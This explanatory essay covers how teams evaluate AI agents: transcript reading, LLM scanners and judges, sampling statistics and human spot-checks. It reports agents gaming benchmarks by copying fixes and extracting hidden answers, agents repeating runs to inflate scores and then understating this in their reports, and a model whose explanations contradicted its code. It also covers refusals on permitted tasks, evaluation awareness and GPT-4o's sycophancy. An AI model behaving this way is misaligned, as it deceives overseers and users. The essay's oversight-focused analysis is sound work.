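The review of τ-bench started with suspicious tasks, whereas UK AISI started with the transcripts in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). It had run nine models ten times on each of 71 hacking puzzles, producing 6,390 transcripts. In each puzzle, the agent had to find a hidden string of text (the "flag") and enter it with a submission tool. The newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of the puzzles at least once, and progress looked steady from the scores alone.

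Staff first read a selection of failed runs from ten puzzles and noted anything odd. They then measured simple properties of all the transcripts, such as their length and how often each tool appeared. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually submitted as the flag. B4 used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 times per attempt.

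The score counted all of these as failures to solve the puzzle, so it didn't distinguish inability from refusal. How much this lowered B4's score depends on how the refusals were spread across puzzles. UK AISI counted a puzzle as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If B4 had refused 30% of the time at random, it would still have made about seven real attempts at each puzzle, and the refusals would have lowered its score only slightly. If it refused every attempt at certain puzzles, its score doesn't show whether it could solve them. There is some evidence that the refusals were concentrated in this way. In a sample of ten puzzles that no model solved, B4 hardly used its programming tools on seven.

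Other models gave up in less obvious ways. Three of the older ones filled 20% to 60% of their messages on the unsolved puzzles with statements that the task was impossible, requests for more information, or instructions to the user. One wrote a long farewell that began "My dearest friend". Two models did very little of the extended reasoning that the testers had switched on, which could also have lowered their scores.

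The study doesn't show how much better any model would have done without these problems, because UK AISI didn't fix them and rerun the puzzles. The models are also old now, the newest dating from May 2025. But the method still applies, and its most important discovery didn't require a sophisticated reader, because a plot of transcript lengths showed where to look. The refund team could make the same plot in minutes, and might find that its agent transfers every gift-card customer to a colleague after two messages.

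### How accurate automated readers are

A team that wants to look for subtler faults in thousands of transcripts will have to use a language model, often called a scanner when it searches for one kind of problem. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how well scanners work. They built four, which looked for:

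- answers that the agent could find without doing the task
- tools that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability
- tasks that an agent could pass by guessing
- unclear requirements for the format of the answer

The researchers ran each of the four scanners with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benchmarks included some they had not used to write the prompts. Five people labelled samples of the transcripts on a scale from 0 (no evidence of a fault) to 3 (a fault that changes whether runs pass).

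The scanners found real faults. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to run three scripts and report the label of a line in the resulting plot. GPT-5.4 read the label from the plotting code without running the full analysis. In a SWE-bench Verified task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it, including the comments.

F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 detecting guessable tasks to 0.14 for Sonnet 4.6 detecting tool failures. Even a scanner that seems fairly accurate can produce mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. GPT-5.4 caught 74% of tool failures and cleared 89% of the runs without one, but only 16% of its flags were right.

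Such a scanner can still save a lot of time. Suppose six of the refund agent's 200 runs contain a tool failure. The scanner would flag about 26 runs, four or five of which would contain real failures. A person who read those 26 would find most of the failures without reading the other 174. But the team could not treat 26 as the number of failures, and it would not know about the one or two the scanner missed.

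Many false alarms occurred because the scanner misinterpreted the test's design. CORE-Bench leaves out software packages so that agents have to install them, and GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as a tool failure. In τ²-bench, it misclassified the simulated customer's messages as leaked information. Running both models helped in some cases. For exposed answers, counting a flag from either model raised recall to 75%, from 70% with GPT-5.4 alone, but produced more false alarms.

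Mohl and colleagues did little to optimize their scanners and regard the results as a reasonable lower bound. However, the people who labelled the final set could see the scanners' reports, so they may sometimes have repeated a scanner's mistake. They also disagreed about borderline cases.

### Objections to reading transcripts

One objection is that better tests would make reading transcripts unnecessary. Most of the faults above were in the benchmarks, and the benchmarks' makers could have removed them in advance. Mohl and colleagues cite an experiment that partly supports this view. An automated audit of a scientific benchmark found 83.3% of its faults without transcripts and 91.7% with them, a gain of only 8.4 percentage points. A team should check its tasks and answer keys before it runs anything.

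Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every route an agent will take, and that foreseeing them gets harder as tasks get longer. This is persuasive, since Buleandra's harness had a defect that affected one model much less than the other. Even a perfect test would show the correct pass rate, but not whether the failures were minor or serious, or whether a small change to the harness would prevent them.

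A more serious objection is that language models bring back the problems of automatic grading. If a team doesn't trust an LLM judge to grade a run, it is odd to trust another language model to read it, and a third model to check the second would be no better. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but the F1 of 0.14 shows that it isn't always easy enough. Having people label a sample avoids an endless series of checkers, because the team then knows roughly how far to trust the scanner on that question.

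Even after reading transcripts carefully, evaluators must make decisions that can determine the result. METR could see from transcripts how GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, but could not tell from the transcripts how to count those runs.

Time and money also limit how many transcripts can be read. If each of UK AISI's 6,390 transcripts had 10,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Using a language model is far cheaper. UK AISI paid about £30 to have one check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that price, checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per question. Longer runs cost more to check, and some evaluations now use 100 million tokens or more on a single task.

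Kirgis and colleagues claim that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. They don't measure this, and it can't always be true. A team should buy more runs if it has already read its transcripts and needs a narrower margin of error, but one that has never read any should probably start there, because extra runs only make a faulty score more precise.

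Choosing which transcripts to read also reduces the work. Arize recommends starting with the cases whose result changed between versions and comparing the two transcripts side by side to find where they diverge. If the refund team's new version fixed 14 tickets and broke 8, that means reading 22 pairs. This is a good way to explain a gain, but it would miss faults that affect both versions equally.

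### Grading the product and reading the path

Anthropic's guide advises teams to grade what an agent produced, not the path it took. It also advises them not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. These recommendations are compatible because the purpose of reading transcripts is to check whether the score is reliable, not to grade the path.

A grader applies a fixed rule to every run. If the rule requires the refund agent to look up the order, then the policy, then the customer's history, it will fail an agent that handles the ticket correctly but does these steps in a different sequence. Anthropic found that such checks break easily because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. A person who reads the transcript can recognize when an unexpected route is valid, or when one that looks normal is not. So it makes sense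 to keep most rules about the route out of the grader and have a person review the route afterwards.

An exception is a step that is itself required, such as the identity check that Anthropic grades in its example of a refund test.

Reading transcripts can also reveal that the environment needs to change. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the project history left over from earlier trials. Starting each trial in a clean environment removes this shortcut and leaves the agent free to work normally. This is better than having a grader penalize every look at the history, since programmers use project history all the time.

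### What transcripts leave out

A transcript contains only what the harness logged, so it won't show that a payment went through before the tool timed out. Closing a ticket might also trigger an automatic email with the wrong amount that the agent's log wouldn't show. Reviewers therefore have to compare the transcript with the payment records and other systems that the run affected. Scanners have the same limitation. Mohl and colleagues note that scanners can't detect a fault in the scoring code if nothing in the transcript reveals it.

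The agent's reasoning may also be missing. In UK AISI's study, more than 75% of the written comments by B5, one of the newest models, were empty. A scanner that checked comments for signs of refusal or resignation found almost none from B5. But a keyword search of the transcripts found an explicit refusal in 10% of B5's runs and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. The scanner covered only a sample of puzzles and left out the separate reasoning that some models produce, so its result was weak evidence that B5 rarely refused or gave up.

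A transcript may not contain all of a model's reasoning. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition of a test can be visible only in its internal activity. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 by giving an investigator interpretability tools, which translate some of that activity into a readable form. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge found evidence that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure doesn't separate cases where the model also mentioned this in writing from cases where it didn't, and cheema complains that Anthropic's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear. A shop that rents its model from another company usually can't examine the model's internal activity, so it should not conclude that there was no suspicious reasoning just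 because the transcript shows none.

An agent's final report can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method of training language models, with 3,000 hours of processor time each. When they made little progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good result. The transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

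Anyone who read only the final reports would have been misled, and reading the transcripts corrected this. It did not settle why the agents behaved this way, and Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. For someone deciding whether to rely on the results, the cause matters less than the fact that the gains were not real.

A quick human reading can also go wrong if the reader relies on the agent's explanations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones in its explanation, and the difference changed what the solution did.

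In a transcript, the agent writes its own messages, but the tools usually produce the results of its actions. When the refund agent writes that it checked the customer's identity, the reviewer should look for the call to the identity tool and read what the tool returned. If the log contains only the agent's messages, the reviewer has nothing to check them against.

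## Periodic human spot-checks

Suppose the refund team has read its transcripts, fixed the faults it found and released the agent. The shop receives 10,000 refund tickets a month, too many for its staff to read, so an LLM judge grades every ticket against the refund policy and passes 92% of them.

Like the held-out score, this 92% could come from a perfect judge or from one that passes many wrong runs. Running the judge again would mostly reproduce its verdicts. To find out which kind of judge it has, the team needs labels from another source for at least some of the tickets.

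It also needs to keep collecting them, because the judge's error rate depends on the runs it grades. Even if nobody changes the judge, it can make more mistakes when a new model writes more convincing closing messages, a new payment tool fails in ways that the judge's instructions don't mention, or customers start asking about gift cards.

Last month's labels are as good as new ones if nothing has changed, but some changes, such as the server faults described earlier, happen without the team's knowledge. It therefore makes sense to review a small sample every week and a larger one after any change to the agent, the judge or the policy. Anthropic advises that occasional human review is enough once a team has carefully calibrated its judge against experts, but it also recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week.

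### The refund agent in production

The team picks 100 passed tickets and 50 failed tickets at random. Reviewers compare each transcript with the policy, the payment records and the identity checks. They find that 6 of the 100 passes were wrong and 5 of the 50 failures were right. The estimated share of correct runs is therefore

0.92 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.873, or about 87%.

The 95% Wilson interval for the 6% is about 3% to 12%. The interval for the 87%, which accounts for the uncertainty in both samples, is about 81% to 90%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the passes, because they make up 92% of the tickets.

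Reviewing only the tickets the judge fails, as many teams would, misses more than two-fifths of the agent's mistakes. Out of 10,000 tickets, the judge fails 800, of which about 720 are wrong, and passes 9,200, of which about 550 are wrong. The mistakes among the passes may also be more harmful, because the shop treats a passed ticket as finished, whereas a failed one can go to a colleague for repair.

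A judge that usually agrees with people can still miss many mistakes. This one agrees with the reviewers on about 94% of tickets, yet it passes 43% of the wrong runs. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

High agreement with human raters is not enough for comparing two versions either. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated experiments with no real difference between the versions. With ratings on a five-point scale, tests on the judge's raw scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. With pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Even a judge that agrees closely with people overall can distort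 a comparison if its remaining errors favour one version.

### Whether the labels must come from people

Independent labels don't have to come from people. A program can check the payment records for all 10,000 tickets to find customers the shop paid twice, which is better than having people review only a sample. Later events, such as a customer disputing a charge with the bank, can also serve as labels, but they may come too late to prevent much harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes an insurance agent whose developers get feedback only through consequences such as financial losses and delayed approvals for patients.

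A second language model is cheaper than a person and can be better informed than the first judge. An ordinary LLM judge grades only the material someone gives it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that run their own checks before giving a verdict. Such a judge could open the customer's record and look for the identity check, which would prevent errors caused by missing evidence.

Two judges built on similar models may misread the policy in the same way, so a second judge may not catch the first one's errors. Suppose each passes 40% of wrong runs. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass only 16% of wrong runs, but if they always make the same mistakes, both will pass 40%. The team can't tell from the verdicts alone which case is closer to the truth.

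Human reviewers are hardest to replace when the correct answer depends on what people want. Whoever owns the refund policy decides whether a goodwill payment was reasonable, and a model's label is only a prediction of that decision. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) gives an optimistic account of panels of AI judges but still includes occasional human audits. The refund team should use records wherever they settle the question and reserve its reviewers' time for the other cases.

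### Random and targeted samples

Reviewers can use a random sample of tickets to estimate how common a fault is. They usually find more faults per hour of reading in a targeted sample, such as tickets that led to complaints or on which the judge had low confidence, but they can't use it to estimate how common those faults are across all tickets.

Random samples of a practical size often miss rare faults. If a review takes ten minutes, 30 transcripts a week take five hours. A fault that affects 5% of tickets has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of appearing at least once in those 30. For a fault that affects 1% of tickets, the chance is only 26%. Reviewers would need to read 299 transcripts, or about ten weeks of samples, to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

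Targeting the sample can greatly improve these odds if the team has some idea where to look. Suppose the agent pays a refund twice on one ticket in 1,000, and only when the refund tool times out, which happens on 2% of tickets. A random sample of 30 tickets has a 3% chance of including a double payment. Among tickets with a timeout, the rate is 5%, so a sample of 30 of those has a 79% chance. It would be wrong to report 5% as the overall rate of double payments, since it applies only to tickets with a timeout.

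A team that relies on small weekly samples will also be slow to notice that the agent or the judge has become worse. Suppose the team reviews 30 random passes a week and investigates if four or more are wrong. At the usual error rate of 6%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 10% of weeks, or five times a year. If the error rate doubles to 12%, the team will still investigate in only about half of weeks. Combining results over several weeks makes the check more sensitive, but a team that looks at the running total every week needs a statistical test designed for repeated looks, or false alarms will accumulate.

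### Stratified sampling

The review of 100 passes and 50 failures used a stratified sample. The team divided the tickets into groups (strata), sampled each group at random, and weighted the results by each group's share of all tickets. The weights are essential because a third of the sample came from the failures. Without weights, the result would be 99 correct runs out of 150, or 66%.

Stratifying the sample can give a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading. With 150 tickets picked at random from the whole month, the standard error would be 2.7 percentage points. With 100 passes and 50 failures, it is 2.2. The best split for estimating overall correctness would be about 135 passes and 15 failures, which gives 2.0. But a team would learn little from 15 failures about why the judge rejects correct runs, so a team that wants to improve its judge may prefer the split of 100 and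 50.

The groups can also be kinds of ticket. If gift-card refunds are rare but cause most of the problems, the team can review a larger fraction of them than of other tickets and still get a sound overall estimate by weighting each group's results by its share of all tickets. This combines some of the benefits of targeted and random samples, provided that the team picks at random within each group and leaves no group out.

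Once reviewers find a fault, the team usually turns it into a test. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) demonstrates this with a financial-analysis agent. Comments from people and a model become automatic tests, and a developer approves each change to the agent until the team trusts the tests enough to automate more of the process. That trust should come from new random samples, because tests built from known faults will pass once the team has fixed those faults, even if the agent has others.

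### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

The judge's verdicts can also improve an estimate after the reviewers have finished. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's pass rate on all tickets and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that people have labelled:

estimate = pass rate on all tickets − average of (judge's verdict − human label) on the labelled tickets,

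where a pass or a correct run counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

Suppose people label 150 random tickets and find 134 correct (89.3%). The judge passed 141 of the same tickets (94%) but only 92% of all the month's tickets, so the sample was probably a little easier than the month as a whole. On the sample, the judge overstated the pass rate by (141 − 134)/150, or 4.7 points, so the corrected estimate for the month is 92 − 4.7, or 87.3%.

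*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to building better judges. A team accepts that its judge is biased, uses the human labels to measure the bias, and uses the judge's many verdicts to reduce random noise. With the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and the error rates from the refund review, the standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 for the 150 human labels alone. Having the judge grade a million tickets instead of 10,000 would hardly reduce it further, because the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's errors, and only more human labels can reduce that uncertainty.

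The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In a refined version of the method, which gives less weight to a less accurate judge, m human labels and N judged tickets are worth about

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

human labels on their own. For the refund judge, ρ² is about 0.47, so 150 labels are worth about 280. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and is too poor to use below 0.2. Stratifying by the judge's verdict achieves much the same gain for a simple pass-or-fail judge, so the refund team doesn't need special software. The newer method is more useful for graded scores and for comparisons between versions.

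The method doesn't correct for a badly chosen sample. If staff label only the tickets that led to complaints, the calculation subtracts the judge's error on those tickets from its pass rate on all tickets. Very small samples are also unreliable, and Arawjo's software doesn't report results based on fewer than 15 human labels.

### Reusing old labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how reusing last month's correction can give wrong results even if the judge stays the same. Teams will be tempted to reuse it because new labels are expensive.

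Suppose the refund judge still passes 99% of right runs and 43% of wrong ones, but a change in the tickets reduces the agent's true rate from 87% to 75%. The judge's pass rate falls from 92% to 85%. If the team assumes that 94% of the runs the judge passes and 10% of the runs it fails are still right, it will estimate a true rate of 82%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 80%. Both estimates are too high because the agent now makes more mistakes, which raises the share of wrong runs among those the judge passes from 6% to 13%.

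Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that avoids this problem. It is the earlier formula for a grader's expected score, rearranged to find the share of correct runs:

c = (pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b),

where a is the probability that the judge passes a wrong run and b the probability that it fails a right one. With a = 0.434, b = 0.009 and a pass rate of 85.2%, c is 75%, the true figure.

The correction works only if a and b haven't changed, and they may well change when the team switches to a new model that makes different mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that the correction can also be less precise than using the same number of human labels to estimate the agent's success rate directly. Even with unlimited judged tickets, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both successful and failed runs gives a more precise estimate only when the agent's true success rate is between about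 17% and 83%. If the judge is right less than about 85% of the time, the human labels alone are always better. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

By the same calculation, the refund judge falls slightly short at a true rate of 87%. This team would do better to label new tickets than to look for a more sophisticated way to reuse old labels.

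### Audit experiments

Even if every ticket is labeled correctly, a team needs A/B tests to find out whether a change has helped customers overall. Schultzberg recommends using them to audit a random sample of the changes a team would otherwise ship on scores alone. These audits serve the same purpose as reviewing a random sample of passed tickets, but they check whole product changes.

The team can compare the audit results with a forecast. In Schultzberg's worked example, changes above the shipping threshold should raise the share of resolved tickets by an average of 0.38 percentage points. Auditing 40% of the roughly 19 such changes in each period gives about eight results. Under the same assumptions, the average of those results would have a standard error of about 0.13 points around the forecast. One period is therefore enough to detect that the benefit has vanished, but not that it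 has halved.

An audit doesn't have to delay a release, because the shop can give most customers the new version and keep a random minority on the old one for comparison.

The benefit of audits also depends on how the team uses the results. Schultzberg simulated a break after which large score gains stopped helping users. After the break, a company without audits shipped 59 changes that didn't help. Updating the shipping formula with audit results reduced this to 31. Using the audits as an alarm, and returning to A/B tests for every change once it went off, reduced it to 23. A team that rarely ships on scores alone would have to audit most of the changes it ships that way to learn anything, but it isn't saving many A/B tests by using scores.

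### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

People sometimes notice a problem that nobody has built a metric for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. The system was a chat model, not an agent that acts through tools, and people tried out a new version before release instead of sampling live conversations. But OpenAI, like the refund team, had to decide whether to ship when the metrics looked good.

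In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and now says releasing it was the wrong decision.

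The A/B test was not fully independent of training, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI uses the same kind of rating in its A/B tests. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well on such a test. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were probably the best independent evidence OpenAI had.

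Those impressions were vague. Some testers worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. One case can't show how much weight such doubts deserve. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that stopped every release over a vague concern might ship very little.

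OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving spot checks more weight. A vague doubt is also a good reason to collect more evidence before deciding. Reviewers could have read a random sample of the new model's replies to people who were angry or planning something rash and compared them with the old model's replies to the same messages.

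### What teams with deployed agents do

Human review is common among teams with deployed agents. Pan and colleagues surveyed developers between July and October 2025 and analysed responses about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the only 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges, and 39% used both. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for human review is about 57% to 86%. The respondents also probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks.

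The 74% includes teams whose experts approve each of the agent's actions before it takes effect, so it is not the share of teams that do spot-checks. Such approval can prevent harm, but it gives no estimate of how often an agent would be wrong if it acted alone unless somebody records and analyses the decisions.

In Pan and colleagues' interviews with 20 teams, every team that used an LLM judge also used human review. The judge rated its confidence in each response, and the teams sent low-confidence cases to experts and randomly sampled some of the high-confidence ones. This design is sensible because it combines a targeted sample with a random one, which can reveal mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence.

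LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* gives similar figures, with 59.8% of organizations using human review and 53.3% using LLM judges. LangChain sells evaluation tools, so its respondents may be more interested in evaluation than most. Neither survey shows how many transcripts teams review, whether they choose them at random, or whether the reviews change what they ship.

### Reviewers who disagree, tire or defer

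Human reviewers are unreliable. Anthropic warns that fatigue and differences between reviewers can reduce the quality of transcript reviews, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged. The calculations above simplify by treating human labels as correct, so reviewer errors affect their results.

Reviewer errors matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose 3% of the refund agent's passes are wrong, and reviewers catch all of them but also wrongly reject 3% of the correct runs. They will report about 6 wrong passes in 100, twice the true number. Missed faults make small samples even less sensitive. If a fault affects 1% of tickets and reviewers notice it only 80% of the time, they have a 21% chance of finding it in 30 transcripts. For a 95% chance, they need 373 transcripts, compared with 299 if they never miss the fault.

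A second reviewer can reduce both kinds of error by labelling some of the same runs without seeing the first reviewer's labels. The shared runs should include some that the first reviewer marked correct and some marked wrong. The team can also measure fatigue by mixing in a few old tickets with known faults and counting how many of those faults the reviewers catch. If two careful reviewers still disagree, the policy itself may be unclear, and its owner should decide what it means.

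A reviewer's deference to the judge is harder to detect because it looks like agreement. A reviewer who first reads the judge's verdict and its fluent explanation may accept them without checking, and the judge's measured error rate will be too low. The team should hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a label. For the same reason, reviewers should look at the payment and identity records before they read the agent's account of what it did.

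Experts can also misjudge an agent's work because the agent knows more than they do. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues published TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. Several of its answers were initially counted as wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

Evidence should be able to overturn a human label, but human labels are still worth collecting. A reviewer who marks a run as wrong should cite the policy clause or payment record that proves it, so a colleague can check the label.
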